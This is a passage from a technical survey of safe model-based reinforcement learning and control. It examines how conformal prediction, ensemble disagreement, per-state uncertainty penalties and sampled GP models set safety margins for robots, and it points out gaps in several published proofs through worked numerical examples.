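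The other way is to score each trajectory by its largest error over the 20 steps and apply the method to these scores. If a new trajectory's score is at most Γ, all 20 of its errors are. Only this one bound has to hold, with δ = 0.05, so 19 calibration trajectories are enough, and Γ is the largest of their scores. The errors within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way, because only whole trajectories have to be exchangeable.

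If errors grow along the plan, a single Γ for all steps tightens the early constraints more than necessary. The designer can fix this by dividing the error at each step by its typical size there, estimated from separate data, before taking the maximum over steps.

A finite bound with 95 per cent coverage requires at least 19 calibration trajectories. The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets, so the bound from any one set may cover less. With 19 trajectories, there is a 13.5 per cent chance (0.9 to the power 19) that the calculated Γ covers fewer than 90 per cent of future trajectories. The designer needs 59 calibration trajectories to be 95 per cent confident that the largest score covers at least 95 per cent of future trajectories.

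The guarantee also applies to one new trajectory at a time. The next 100 trajectories all stay within Γ only if the largest of the 119 scores belongs to one of the original 19, which has probability 19/119, or 16 per cent. A GP bound with δ = 0.05 covers all later episodes together with probability 0.95 if its assumptions hold.

### When the policy changes

An agent that uses Γ to choose a new policy also changes the data that Γ has to cover. Suppose the robot car's old policy reaches the dusty patch in one trajectory out of 100. The model's error in the stopping distance is 0.3 metres on the patch and at most 0.02 metres elsewhere. If one of 99 calibration trajectories reaches the patch, Γ is at most 0.02. If a faster policy then reaches the patch in half of its trajectories, the error exceeds Γ at least half the time, instead of 5 per cent.

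The model is as accurate in each place as before, but the car now more often visits places where the model is less accurate. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes this as a covariate shift, in which the distribution of states changes but the distribution of errors at any given state does not. To account for this, the paper divides the states into regions and enlarges the error bound in each to allow for a shift within that region.

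Recalibrating under the new policy may not give a margin that stays valid. After the faster policy produces errors of 0.3 metres, the designer adds a margin of that size, and the car now stops before it reaches the patch. The next calibration data contain only small errors, so the designer shrinks the margin and the car drives onto the patch again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in settings where other agents, such as drivers or pedestrians, react to the robot. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a stable margin, one whose resulting policy no longer shifts the data.

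Another remedy is to give more weight to calibration trajectories that the new policy makes more likely. In the car example, the one calibration trajectory that reached the patch would count as much as the other 98 together, so the result would depend heavily on a single run. If no trajectory had reached the patch, reweighting could not help. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that the probability ratios needed to compute the weights are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. The paper also assumes a safe initial policy.

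*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) keeps the old bound and adds an offset for the change of policy. This can give a guarantee for the next policy, but the designer must know how much a change of policy can change the errors. That depends on how sensitively the real system responds, which is much the same problem as finding its Lipschitz constant.

According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one method recalibrates repeatedly and converges under certain conditions, but it does not guarantee coverage after each policy update. Another adapts its bound while the system runs and guarantees coverage only on average over the long run.

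### Adjusting the bound online

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does without exchangeability. It replaces the fixed δ with a value δ_t that changes after every step:

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + κ(δ − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the error at step t exceeded the bound Γ_t and 0 otherwise, and κ is a step size. Γ_t is the 1 − δ_t quantile of the recorded errors. With δ = κ = 0.05, a miss lowers δ_t by 0.0475, which widens the bound, and δ_t takes 19 steps without a miss to return to its earlier value.

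The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. When δ_t falls to 0 or below, the bound is infinite, so the next step can't be a miss and δ_t rises. When it reaches 1 or more, every error counts as a miss and δ_t falls. So δ_t never strays more than κ outside the range from 0 to 1, which limits how far the number of misses can depart from δ times the number of steps. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, give the resulting formula for T steps:

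|share of misses − δ| ≤ (max(δ, 1 − δ) + κ)/(T·κ)

This bound holds for any sequence of errors, even one chosen by an adversary. For δ = κ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 20/T. At T = 20 it equals 1, so any share of misses satisfies the bound, but at T = 1,000 the share must lie between 3 and 7 per cent.

The formula concerns only the average miss rate over all steps. A rule that ignored the data and gave an infinite bound at 19 steps out of 20, and a bound too small to hold at the twentieth, would also miss 5 per cent of the time. If a car spends 95 of every 100 steps in an open corridor and 5 beside a wall, the bound may fail at exactly those 5. A planner also cannot use an infinite bound, because no action satisfies a constraint with an infinite margin. If the program caps the bound, the proof no longer applies as it stands.

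### From conformal bounds to safety margins

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, consider robots whose mass, friction and other hidden properties change between episodes. Their shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and looks for actions whose predicted clearance from the obstacles exceeds

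2 · L · Γ_t

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the clearance function. The factor of 2 is there because the model may misplace both the robot and the obstacle by up to Γ_t. With L = 1 and Γ_t = 5 centimetres, the margin is 10 centimetres. If the prediction error is at most Γ_t, the real clearance is positive, so this part of the argument is correct.

Kwon and colleagues assume that at every step the error stays within Γ_t with probability at least 1 − δ. Their theorem then bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where ε̄ is the long-run share of steps at which no action has enough clearance. Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their data are not exchangeable.

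The conclusion is still almost right. If the shield finds a suitable action whenever one exists, then at every unsafe step either the bound failed or no action had enough clearance. The long-run share of unsafe steps is therefore at most δ + ε̄, and proving this requires only the long-run miss rate. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0.1, the limit is 0.120 instead of 0.118.

The theorem is uninformative if the robot often has no acceptable action, because nothing limits ε̄. In a 1,000-step episode, the shield also spends the first 100 steps collecting errors without applying the conformal margin. If the procedure restarts in each episode with κ = 0.05, the formula above allows a miss rate of up to 4.3 per cent over the remaining 900 steps, even though the target is 2 per cent.

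Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, apply the method to the constraint itself. Let H(x) be a measure of safety that is negative in unsafe states. Their controller requires

H(predicted next state) ≥ 0.3 · H(current state) + S

so that H may shrink by at most 70 per cent per step. S is a conformal bound on past errors in the difference between H at the next state and 0.3·H at the current one. Because these errors are already in the units of the constraint, the designer needs no Lipschitz constant.

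According to Zhou and colleagues' theorem, this gives safety with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. The proof takes that probability from the adaptive method, which guarantees only a long-run rate, so the conclusion does not follow. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025) make the same inference in an earlier version, *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*. The gap matters here, unlike in the shielding theorem, because the claim is about individual steps.

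In simulation with δ = 0.02, the controller stayed safe throughout training in all 100 cart-pole runs and in 98 of 100 quadrotor runs. Without S, only 19 cart-pole runs and no quadrotor runs were safe. The margin clearly helped, but the 98 per cent does not confirm the theorem, because δ applies to each step and the experiment counted whole runs. If each step failed independently with probability 0.02, only 13 per cent of runs would complete 100 steps without a failure. The term 0.3·H probably explains the better result, since an error that exceeds S by less than this term does no harm.

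The weakest proof is the one by Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent controls traffic lights at 16 simulated intersections. A learned score measures how far traffic is from an uncongested state, and the agent looks for actions that reduce the score in its model. The theorem says that this also works in reality if the relative model error is below a threshold, which they calculate as 0.089. Their measured error is 0.074, so they conclude that the condition holds. There are several problems with this:

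- The threshold depends on the Jacobian of the real dynamics, which measures how strongly the next state responds to the current one. Chandra and colleagues don't know it and use the model's instead, with a bound of 1.23. If the real value is above 1.68, the threshold falls below 0.074.
- The 0.074 is an average over held-out data, but the proof uses it as a limit in each state. An error of 0.74 in a tenth of the states and zero elsewhere has the same average.
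- In the proof, the threshold is also divided by the typical size of the state, but this factor is missing from the theorem. With it, the measured error passes only if that size is below 1.2, which depends on the units.
- The score contains squares, and like x² it has no Lipschitz constant unless the states are bounded.

The conformal intervals do not close these gaps, because they concern the traffic forecasts that the agent receives as input, and the safety proof never uses the intervals. Chandra and colleagues report that 95.2 per cent of simulated episodes had no violation, compared with 69 per cent for a standard learning algorithm. This result is experimental evidence for the controller, but the theorem does not explain it.

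### When all the networks make the same mistake

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and extrapolate differently elsewhere. The spread σ of their predictions therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty with little computation, and it remains practical for camera images and for data sets too large for an ordinary GP.

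But σ measures only how far the predictions differ from each other, so an error shared equally by all the networks leaves it unchanged. Five networks trained on the clean floor might all predict stopping distances between 0.99 and 1.01 metres on the dusty patch, where the true distance is 1.3 metres. Adding more networks would only produce more predictions near 1.0. A penalty on disagreement in the agent's cost function would also miss this shared error.

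Designers can recalibrate σ with conformal prediction. They divide each held-out error by σ, take the k-th smallest ratio q, and use q·σ as the bound. On exchangeable data, the bound has the stated coverage, and it is wider where the networks disagree. The same recalibration works for a σ that doesn't come from an ensemble. Chandra and colleagues, for example, forecast traffic with a network that outputs σ along with its prediction, and they calculate q separately for groups of places with similar past errors.

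The coverage is still only an average over states. Suppose 96 per cent of the held-out steps are on the clean floor, where the error is at most 2σ, and 4 per cent are on the patch, where it is 30σ. With enough data and δ = 0.05, q is at most 2. The bound then fails at every step on the patch but still meets its target of 95 per cent coverage.

Cao and Bansal trained an ensemble on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car on a normal surface, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low and did not differ noticeably between the inside and outside of the zone, so the safety filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle. A better ensemble would probably not have helped, because the training data already covered those positions, but only on the normal surface. A GP's σ would probably have stayed low too, since it depends on where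 the data are and not on whether new measurements fit.

The filter in that test, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats a state as unsafe when the networks' disagreement is above a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that at least a chosen share of familiar transitions, those similar to the training data, fall below it. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers. Even an infinite threshold, which would flag nothing, would meet the requirement. On a simulated robot arm, however, Cao and Bansal found that the networks disagreed so often that the filter kept intervening and the robot stalled.

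### Bounds in latent space

Many robots now plan with a latent world model. A neural network, the encoder, compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent, and the dynamics model predicts the next latent instead of the next physical state. The designer can apply conformal prediction to the distance between the predicted latent and the one the encoder computes from the next image.

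Cao and Bansal do this with the adaptive method. Their filter finds the lowest predicted safety value among all latents within the current bound and intervenes if that value is too low. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. The filter reacts only after the model has been wrong, so it may be too late if the first large error causes a crash.

To keep the search among plausible latents, Cao and Bansal cap the bound at a value from a separate calibration, and their theorem accounts for this cap. But with the settings for their real robot arm, the theorem implies only that in at least 75 per cent of trajectories, the bound fails at no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the T steps. Over 150 steps, or ten seconds, that limit is 56 per cent. They acknowledge that their method has no formal safety guarantee. They also note that the theorem needs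 new trajectories to be exchangeable with the calibration data, which may not hold if those data contain no recovery actions.

Even a perfect prediction of the latent would not guarantee safety. Latents have no physical unit, so an error of 0.1 may correspond to a millimetre or a metre. Dividing every latent by ten also divides the error by ten, without making the model any better at predicting the world. The encoder may also discard the information that distinguishes a dangerous state from a safe one. If it gives the same latent to a ball with a clear path and a ball with a block in front of it, the latent error can be zero while the ball hits the block.

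Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, summarise earlier proofs that a safety certificate on the latent needs two margins. One covers the error of the latent dynamics. The other covers the "fiber defect", which is how far safety can fall from one state to another with the same latent. For a latent z with a reference state x_z, every state x that the system can reach and that has this latent satisfies

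H(x) ≥ H(x_z) − D(z)

where D(z) is the defect. Calculating D(z) requires the true states, which a robot that sees only images doesn't have.

Mootz and colleagues tested the consequences in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and one block. They trained a classifier to score how dangerous each action was, and used conformal prediction to choose a threshold so that the filter would accept at most 2 per cent of dangerous actions. Because actions within an episode are related, they took only one dangerous action from each of 598 episodes. They then set the threshold at the 11th smallest score.

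When the filter used the latent of an ordinary world model, it accepted 1.8 per cent of all dangerous actions, as intended, but 15.3 per cent of those in which the danger came from the block. The overall rate stayed low because most of the dangerous actions involved the walls. Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair.

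Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little, and the filter still accepted 11.6 per cent of the block dangers. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter accepted 2.9 per cent of them, and it refused 16 per cent of safe actions, compared with 30 per cent with the ordinary latent. All these figures are for random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the conformal bound to actions that a planner proposes.

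## How can the margin be made smaller without losing the guarantee?

The error bound from a Gaussian process (GP) is small where the agent has data and large elsewhere. A single margin Δ has to be based on the largest value, so it tightens the constraint on every policy to cover model error in places the policy may never visit. With errors of 0.002 metres on the dusty patch and 0.0001 metres elsewhere, the robot car's worst-case margin was 50, which rules out every policy, even though a policy that stays on the clean floor needs a margin of only 2.5.

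Researchers have reduced unnecessary margin in two ways. Some add a penalty for uncertainty to each state, so that a policy's total penalty reflects only the errors it may encounter. Others draw many random models and accept a policy only if it is safe in all of them.

### A charge at each state

Let e(x, a) be a bound on the straight-line model error for action a in state x. By the overlap bound, each step adds at most λ·e(x_t, a_t) to the gap between modelled and true cost, where λ (from here on the weight of the charge) is T·C_max/σ_w. Instead of subtracting a margin from the threshold, the designer can keep d and raise the cost:

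c̃(x, a) = c(x, a) + λ · e(x, a)

The expected total of c̃ in the model is J_c(π, f) plus the expected total of the charges. Requiring it to be at most d is therefore the same as requiring

J_c(π, f) ≤ d − Δ(π), where Δ(π) = λ · E_f Σ_t e(x_t, a_t)

So the charge is a safety margin that depends on the policy, and the agent can compute it by simulation.

For the car, λ is 500, which gives a charge of 1 for each step on the patch and 0.05 for each step elsewhere. Let d = 10. A route that spends two steps on the patch has a total charge of 4.4, so it passes if its modelled cost is at most 5.6. A route that avoids the patch passes with a modelled cost of up to 7.5. A route with ten steps on the patch has a charge of 12 and fails even if its modelled cost is zero.

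The charge also steers the optimiser away from the patch, which a uniform margin does not. According to As and colleagues, a uniform margin would have to match the largest charge to give the same protection. A margin that large can push the threshold to zero, where common algorithms for constrained problems have trouble finding any acceptable policy.

### Counting visits

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee of this kind for discounted costs in a system with finitely many states. Their algorithm is called CAP. If η(x, a) bounds the fraction of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, the charge per step is

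γ · C_max/(1 − γ) · η(x, a)

where γ is again the discount factor and C_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible future cost. With S states, A actions and n(x, a) past trials of action a in state x, they set

η(x, a) = √( S/(8·n(x, a)) · ln(4SA/δ) )

Any policy that meets the tightened constraint is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing δ with δ/K extends this guarantee to cover K episodes of learning.

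The formula requires a great deal of data. For a grid of 64 states with four actions and δ = 0.05, η is 8.9/√n, where n is the number of trials of each action in each state. With fewer than 80 trials, η exceeds 1 and is useless as a bound on a fraction. With γ = 0.98 and C_max = 1, the charge is 437/√n per step, and keeping the total charge below 5 requires n to be about 19 million. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the proven charge may be so cautious that no policy satisfies the constraint.

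In practice they therefore use a charge of κ/√n and adjust κ after each episode:

κ ← κ + step size × (measured cost − d)

without letting κ fall below zero. If d = 10 and the step size is 0.01, an episode that costs 14 raises κ by 0.04, and one that costs 6 lowers it by the same amount. This rule keeps lowering κ while the real cost is below d and raises it only after the cost has exceeded d. It therefore steers the average cost towards the threshold, and some episodes will probably exceed it. In the larger problems the measured cost comes from one episode, so a lucky episode also lowers κ.

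For continuous states, CAP computes its penalty from an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts a standard deviation for the next state, and the penalty is proportional to the largest of these. That standard deviation includes process noise, so the penalty may stay large in a gusty corridor even after the networks have learned its dynamics well. The planner must still choose an action when too few of the action sequences it has tried meet the penalized constraint, so it continues its search from the sequences with the lowest penalized cost, even if that cost exceeds the limit d.

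### Falling back on a known policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the charge to decide when the agent should stop following its new policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, requires a prior policy that is already known to be safe, for example from cautious training in a simulator. Before each action a_t, the agent computes

cost so far + γ^t · Q(x_t, a_t)

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the discounted cost of taking a_t and following the prior policy from then on. If the total is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the prior policy's action.

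Suppose d = 10 and the discounted cost so far is 3 after 34 steps, when γ^t is about 0.5. An action with Q = 12 gives a total of 9, so the agent may take it. With Q = 16 the total is 11, and the prior policy takes over.

To make Q pessimistic, SOOPER adds a charge of λ·‖σ(x, a)‖ at every step, where ‖σ‖ is the length of the vector of GP standard deviations. The proof uses the weight

λ = C_max · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d_x) · β/σ_w

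or the kernel's largest value in place of C_max if that is larger. Apart from the factor 1 + √d_x, this is the overlap bound with β·‖σ‖ as the model error. For γ = 0.98, C_max = 1, d_x = 4, β = 8.1 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is about 11,900 per metre. If ‖σ‖ is the same everywhere, the total charge stays below 2 only if ‖σ‖ is below 3.4 micrometres.

Some of the margin isn't needed for the guarantee. The overlap argument works without the extra factor, which is 3 in this example. The margin added for one step also never needs to exceed γ·C_max/(1 − γ), or 49, because the model's error at that step can't change the future cost by more than that. In an unexplored state where all four standard deviations are 0.1, the published formula adds about 2,400, but adding 49 would be enough to keep the bound valid.

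SOOPER adds a margin for fewer steps than CAP. CAP adds one for every uncertain state on a new policy's route, while SOOPER adds one only for the proposed action and the states the prior policy would visit afterward. Earlier steps need no margin because the agent has already measured their constraint cost. The agent can therefore enter an unfamiliar area one step at a time, as long as the model has little uncertainty about the prior policy's route out.

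However, the published safety proof has a gap. One step assumes that the future cost from the state the agent reaches is no larger than the average over all states the noise could have produced. Suppose d = 10, the model is perfect, and there is no discounting. An action leads with equal probability to a state with a future cost of 4 or 15 under the prior policy. The average is 9.5, so the agent may take the action. If it reaches the state with a future cost of 4, it may then choose a riskier action with a predicted cost of 9.9. From the other state, its cost is 15. The expected cost is therefore (9.9 + 15)/2 = 12.45, which exceeds d even though every action the agent chose passed the test.

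The argument holds without noise, but then σ_w is zero and λ is infinite. One possible repair is to track how much each new action raises the prior policy's expected cost, and to stop when the total increase reaches the slack available at the start. If the prior policy's cost at the start is 5, the first action uses 4.5 of the available 5. After the lucky outcome the agent may add only 0.5, so the expected cost is (4.5 + 15)/2 = 9.75.

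The assumption about the prior policy is also strong, because from every state, that policy's expected cost must be no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. This includes states that only the new policy would reach, where the prior policy may never have been tested. In the implementation, Wendl and colleagues replace the GP's σ with the standard deviation across an ensemble of neural networks, so the theorem applies to the implementation only if that ensemble is calibrated.

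### Disagreement between simulators

*SPiDR*, by As and colleagues, is for robots that train entirely in simulation. It builds on domain randomisation, a common method that trains a policy in many simulators with randomly chosen physical properties, such as friction or motor strength. A policy that is safe on average over these simulators may still be unsafe on the real robot, so *SPiDR* adds a penalty to the cost.

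The proof adds a penalty at each step, proportional to the largest Wasserstein distance between any simulator's prediction and reality. The paper gives the penalty's weight as γ·L_C/(1 − γ), where L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the future cost. But summing the discounted penalties over an episode already supplies the factor 1/(1 − γ), so a weight of γ·L_C is enough. For γ = 0.98, the published weight is 50 times too large, which doesn't compromise safety but would rule out many safe policies.

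Because that distance is unknown, SPiDR has n simulators predict the next state for each state and action, and adds a penalty of λ·v(x, a), where v is the sum of the variances of the predicted coordinates. If four simulators predict that the car will be at 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06 metres, v is 0.0005 square metres. If their disagreement halves, v falls to a quarter, although a bound on the distance should fall only by half. The weight λ may therefore be too small when the simulators disagree slightly, even if it is large enough when they disagree a lot.

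As and colleagues' theorem deals with this by assuming that the predictions always differ from their mean by at least some average distance c_3. It then bounds the distance to reality by

C_1·v + C_2·ε + √(C_3/n) + C_4/n

where C_1 is 2/c_3 and ε here measures how far the real dynamics and each simulator are from the mixture of all the simulators. The designer could cover the last three terms by raising λ, because v is never below c_3². But they can be enormous. For eight simulators, a state space ten metres across and 95 per cent confidence, the term √(C_3/n) is more than 17 metres. C_3 and C_4 also grow with the number of states, so the theorem does not cover continuous ones. It makes disagreement a plausible measure of error but doesn't provide a usable weight.

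As and colleagues recommend choosing the weight by experiment. The designer estimates the typical size of v in simulation and picks a range of weights for which the charge is about as large as the cost. The designer then runs the real robot with the largest weight and lowers the weight until the measured cost is close to d. The first run is safe only if the largest weight was large enough, which depends on the designer's judgement of the simulator.

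As with neural networks, disagreement among the simulators misses errors they all share. The theorem does not rule such errors out, but ε would then be very large.

| Algorithm | Measure of model error | Weight in the proof | Charge in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP (Ma and colleagues) | Misplaced probability η | γ·C_max/(1 − γ) | κ/√n or a network's standard deviation, with κ adjusted after each episode |
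| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | GP standard deviation ‖σ‖ | C_max·γ/(1 − γ)·(1 + √d_x)·β/σ_w | Standard deviation across an ensemble in place of ‖σ‖ |
| SPiDR (As and colleagues) | Wasserstein distance to reality | γ·L_C (printed as γ·L_C/(1 − γ)) | Variance across simulators, with a tuned weight |

### Drawing many models

Even with the right weight, the charges don't account for errors that cancel each other. In the earlier four-step example, replacing the model's transitions with real ones, one at a time, changed the expected cost by 0.5, 1.0 and −0.2. The true gap was the sum of these changes, 1.3, but the charges have to cover the size of each change separately, so they total at least 1.7.

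Tubes have the same problem. Suppose a robot's wheels may be up to 1 per cent larger or smaller than the model assumes, and the robot drives ten metres out and ten metres back. Whatever the wheel size, the robot ends where it started. But a tube that adds a centimetre of error for every metre driven is 20 centimetres wide on each side when the robot returns, because it allows for wheels that are too large on the way out and too small on the way back.

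The designer can avoid this by simulating complete models, each with one wheel size throughout. For expected-cost constraints, Vignola and colleagues draw M functions f^1, …, f^M from the GP before learning begins and require

J_c(π, f^m) ≤ d − Δ for every m

M must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one sampled function is within ζ of f* in every coordinate, for every state and action. Suppose that function is f^17. The designer doesn't know this, but an accepted policy has passed the test in all M models, including f^17. Applying the three-line argument to f^17 alone, in place of f, then gives J_c(π, f*) ≤ d. This works for whichever policy the agent selects, because f^17 is close to f* at every state and action.

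The usual formula still gives Δ from ζ, but ζ is now a distance the designer chooses. The samples represent the agent's uncertainty about f*, and Δ only has to cover the gap between f* and the nearest sample.

### How many samples?

The answer depends on the probability that one random function lands within ζ of f*. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) bounds this using the small-ball probability, which is the probability that a draw from a zero-mean GP stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The small-ball probability equals exp(−φ(ζ)), where φ is called the small-ball exponent.

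Here the target is f*, which may differ from the GP's mean μ. Moving the target by a function h multiplies the probability by at least exp(−½‖h‖²), where ‖h‖ is the RKHS norm. For a single Gaussian number, this takes one line of algebra. The density at h + z is proportional to

exp(−½(h + z)²) = exp(−½h²) · exp(−½z²) · exp(−hz)

A small interval centered at h has at least exp(−½h²) times the probability of an equally wide interval centered at zero. This holds because the interval around zero contains −z whenever it contains z, and the average of exp(−hz) and exp(hz) is at least 1.

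Since the norm of f* − μ is at most B in each coordinate, and the coordinates are drawn independently, one sample is close in all of them with probability at least

p = exp(−d_x·(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

All M samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M, which is at most δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

or roughly ln(1/δ)/p.

Let B = 1, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05. For two state dimensions, p is exp(−7), or about 0.0009, and the number of samples M is about 3,300. For four dimensions, p is exp(−14) and M is about 3.6 million. For six, M is about 4 billion. In the two-dimensional case, lowering δ to 0.001 raises M only to about 7,600, but raising B to 2 with δ still at 0.05 raises it to about 66,000.

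### The trade between ζ and M

A smaller ζ reduces the margin but raises φ, and M grows exponentially with φ. As a rough model, suppose each coordinate of a GP draw behaves like ten independent values with standard deviation α. Then φ = 3 corresponds to a ζ of about 1.1α. But when B = 1, the GP's mean is already within α of f* everywhere, so a "close" sample at this ζ is no improvement on the mean. For ζ = 0.1α, φ is about 25, and two dimensions require about 8 × 10²² samples. Halving this ζ would halve Δ but multiply M by about a million.

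For real kernels, the trade-off gets steeper as ζ shrinks, because the sample must match finer details of f*. Prajapat and colleagues quote bounds on φ for two common kernels. For the squared-exponential kernel, φ grows at most like (ln(1/ζ))^(1+d), where d here is the total number of state coordinates and actions. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the bound grows like (1/ζ)^(d/ν), where ν measures smoothness.

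Vignola and colleagues describe their sample count as a conservative worst-case bound and say far fewer samples are enough in practice. The theorem doesn't cover those smaller numbers, though they may well be enough for ordinary machines. With p = 0.0009, the proven probability that ten samples include a close one is only 0.9 per cent. Their larger experiments replace the GP draws with an ensemble of neural networks, for which no such bound exists.

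### Using data to correct the samples

The functions f^1, …, f^M are samples from the GP prior, so many of them soon contradict the agent's measurements. Vignola and colleagues keep the same samples but clip them after each episode to the GP's current confidence interval, moving any value outside μ ± βσ to the nearer end.

As long as the interval contains f*, clipping never moves a sample further from f*, so the close sample stays close. Suppose f* is 0.32 at some input and the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.4. A sample with the value 0.7 is clipped to 0.4, which reduces its error from 0.38 to 0.08, and a value already inside the interval doesn't change. The designer therefore has to allow for the chance that no sample is close to f* only once, at the initial draw, however many episodes follow.

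They also clip the samples to within B prior standard deviations of the prior guess before the first episode. Among a few million Gaussian values, the most extreme is about five standard deviations from the mean, and a sample that far off could make every policy look dangerous. After clipping, every sample belongs to the set of dynamics under which at least one known policy meets the tightened threshold, so the safety constraints always leave the agent at least one policy.

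As the intervals shrink, the samples become more alike and rule out fewer policies, but the margin Δ stays fixed because it depends only on ζ. Once β·σ is below ζ everywhere, the GP's mean is closer to f* than any sample is guaranteed to be, so the designer could use the mean to calculate a smaller margin.

Prajapat and colleagues instead draw their samples from the GP after fitting it to data. These draws agree with the measurements, so one would expect fewer of them to be enough, but the proven count is usually higher. Their formula replaces B²/2 with a constant that depends on the data and contains the term

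½ · β² · Σ_i σ²(u_i)/σ_w²

summed over the measured inputs u_i. With β = 8.1, α = 1, σ_w = 0.1 and ten measurements far apart, this term is about 325. Before the data, B²/2 was 0.5. The increase comes from the proof, which allows for the largest error in the confidence interval at every measured input and still uses the small-ball probability from before the data.

### Discarding samples during a run

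Prajapat and colleagues use the samples in model predictive control (MPC), where every state has to satisfy the constraint. At each step, their planner searches for one sequence of actions that is safe in all the sampled models. They surround each simulated trajectory with a tube that covers only ζ and the largest possible noise. This tube still grows with the Lipschitz constant L, but it starts much smaller. The real trajectory stays inside at least one of these tubes with probability at least 1 − δ.

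Recursive feasibility is harder to prove with samples. The standard proof shifts the old plan by one step, and the shifted plan has to be valid in every sampled model. In a model that is far from f*, the new measurement may move the predicted trajectory far enough to break a constraint.

The planner therefore discards such models. After measuring the new state, it simulates the rest of the old plan again in each model. If a state on the new trajectory is further from the corresponding state on the old one than a sample within ζ of f* would allow, the planner drops that model for good. When L is the Lipschitz constant of f* and w̄ is the largest noise, the limit at step i is

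c_i = L^i·(ζ + w̄) + 2ζ·(1 + L + … + L^(i−1))

The first term carries forward the prediction error in the latest measurement. The second accounts for a difference of up to ζ between the sample and f* on both the old and the new trajectory. A close sample never exceeds these limits, so it is always kept. For the models that are kept, the shifted plan has moved by at most c_i. Because the margin increases by exactly c_i from step i to step i + 1, the shifted plan remains valid.

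This makes the margins larger than the tube alone requires. For ζ = w̄ = 0.005 and L = 1.1, the tube has a radius of 0.033 after three steps, but the margin there is c_0 + c_1 + c_2 = 0.064. If the designer knows that every sampled model also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.1, the second term disappears and the margin falls to 0.033, the tube's radius.

The plan must also end in a terminal set where one fixed action keeps every sampled model inside. A pendulum hanging down meets this condition easily, but one balancing upright does not, because it needs constant correction. Prajapat and colleagues note that adding feedback to the predictions can relax this condition.

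### Scenario optimisation makes a different assumption

An older method, scenario optimisation, also draws random models and imposes the constraint on each. It assumes that the real system is another draw from the same distribution, and bounds the probability that such a draw violates the constraint. As noted earlier, if a policy is fixed in advance and is safe on about 300 draws, we can be 95 per cent confident that it is unsafe on at most 1 per cent of the distribution. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the dimension of the state or on B.

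However, if the designer used the same draws to choose the policy, they are no longer an independent test of it. Scenario theory can account for this reuse, but Prajapat and colleagues note that in non-convex problems, which include most planning with nonlinear dynamics, it typically gives a guarantee only after the optimisation has finished.

The statement is also weaker for someone with only one machine. The 1 per cent refers to a population of machines distributed like the GP's draws, and that one machine may be in the unsafe 1 per cent every day. An f* with a finite RKHS norm is also not a typical draw from the GP. The small-ball theorem needs only a sample near f*, so it holds for every fixed f* whose difference from the prior guess has a norm of at most B. This stronger guarantee is why the theorem needs millions of samples where scenario optimisation may need hundreds.

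### Choosing between charges and samples

Sampling can be less conservative than a GP-based margin when model errors persist from one step to the next, as with the wheels. With enough samples, the only tightening beyond the worst sampled model is the margin Δ for the chosen ζ. But Δ applies to every policy, including one that stays in well-known states. A GP-based margin can be almost zero in those states, so it may allow a policy that the sampled constraints rule out.

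Sampling models takes much more computation than adding a penalty to the cost at each step. With a penalty, the agent simulates only one model, although SPiDR also needs n predictions to compute the penalty at each step. With 3,300 sampled models, 100 simulated episodes per model to average out the noise, and 50 steps per episode, testing a single policy takes 16.5 million model steps. With 3.6 million sampled models, it takes 18 billion. The simulations can run in parallel, but the agent has to repeat them for every policy it considers.

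For expected-cost constraints, SOOPER and the sampling method of Vignola and colleagues both assume Gaussian noise of known size and a known B. If B is too small, the penalty may be too low and all the samples may be far from f*. SPiDR's proof doesn't require B, but it does require L_C and a bound on how far the simulators are from reality. Sampling-based MPC requires B, the Lipschitz constant of f* and a bound on the noise.

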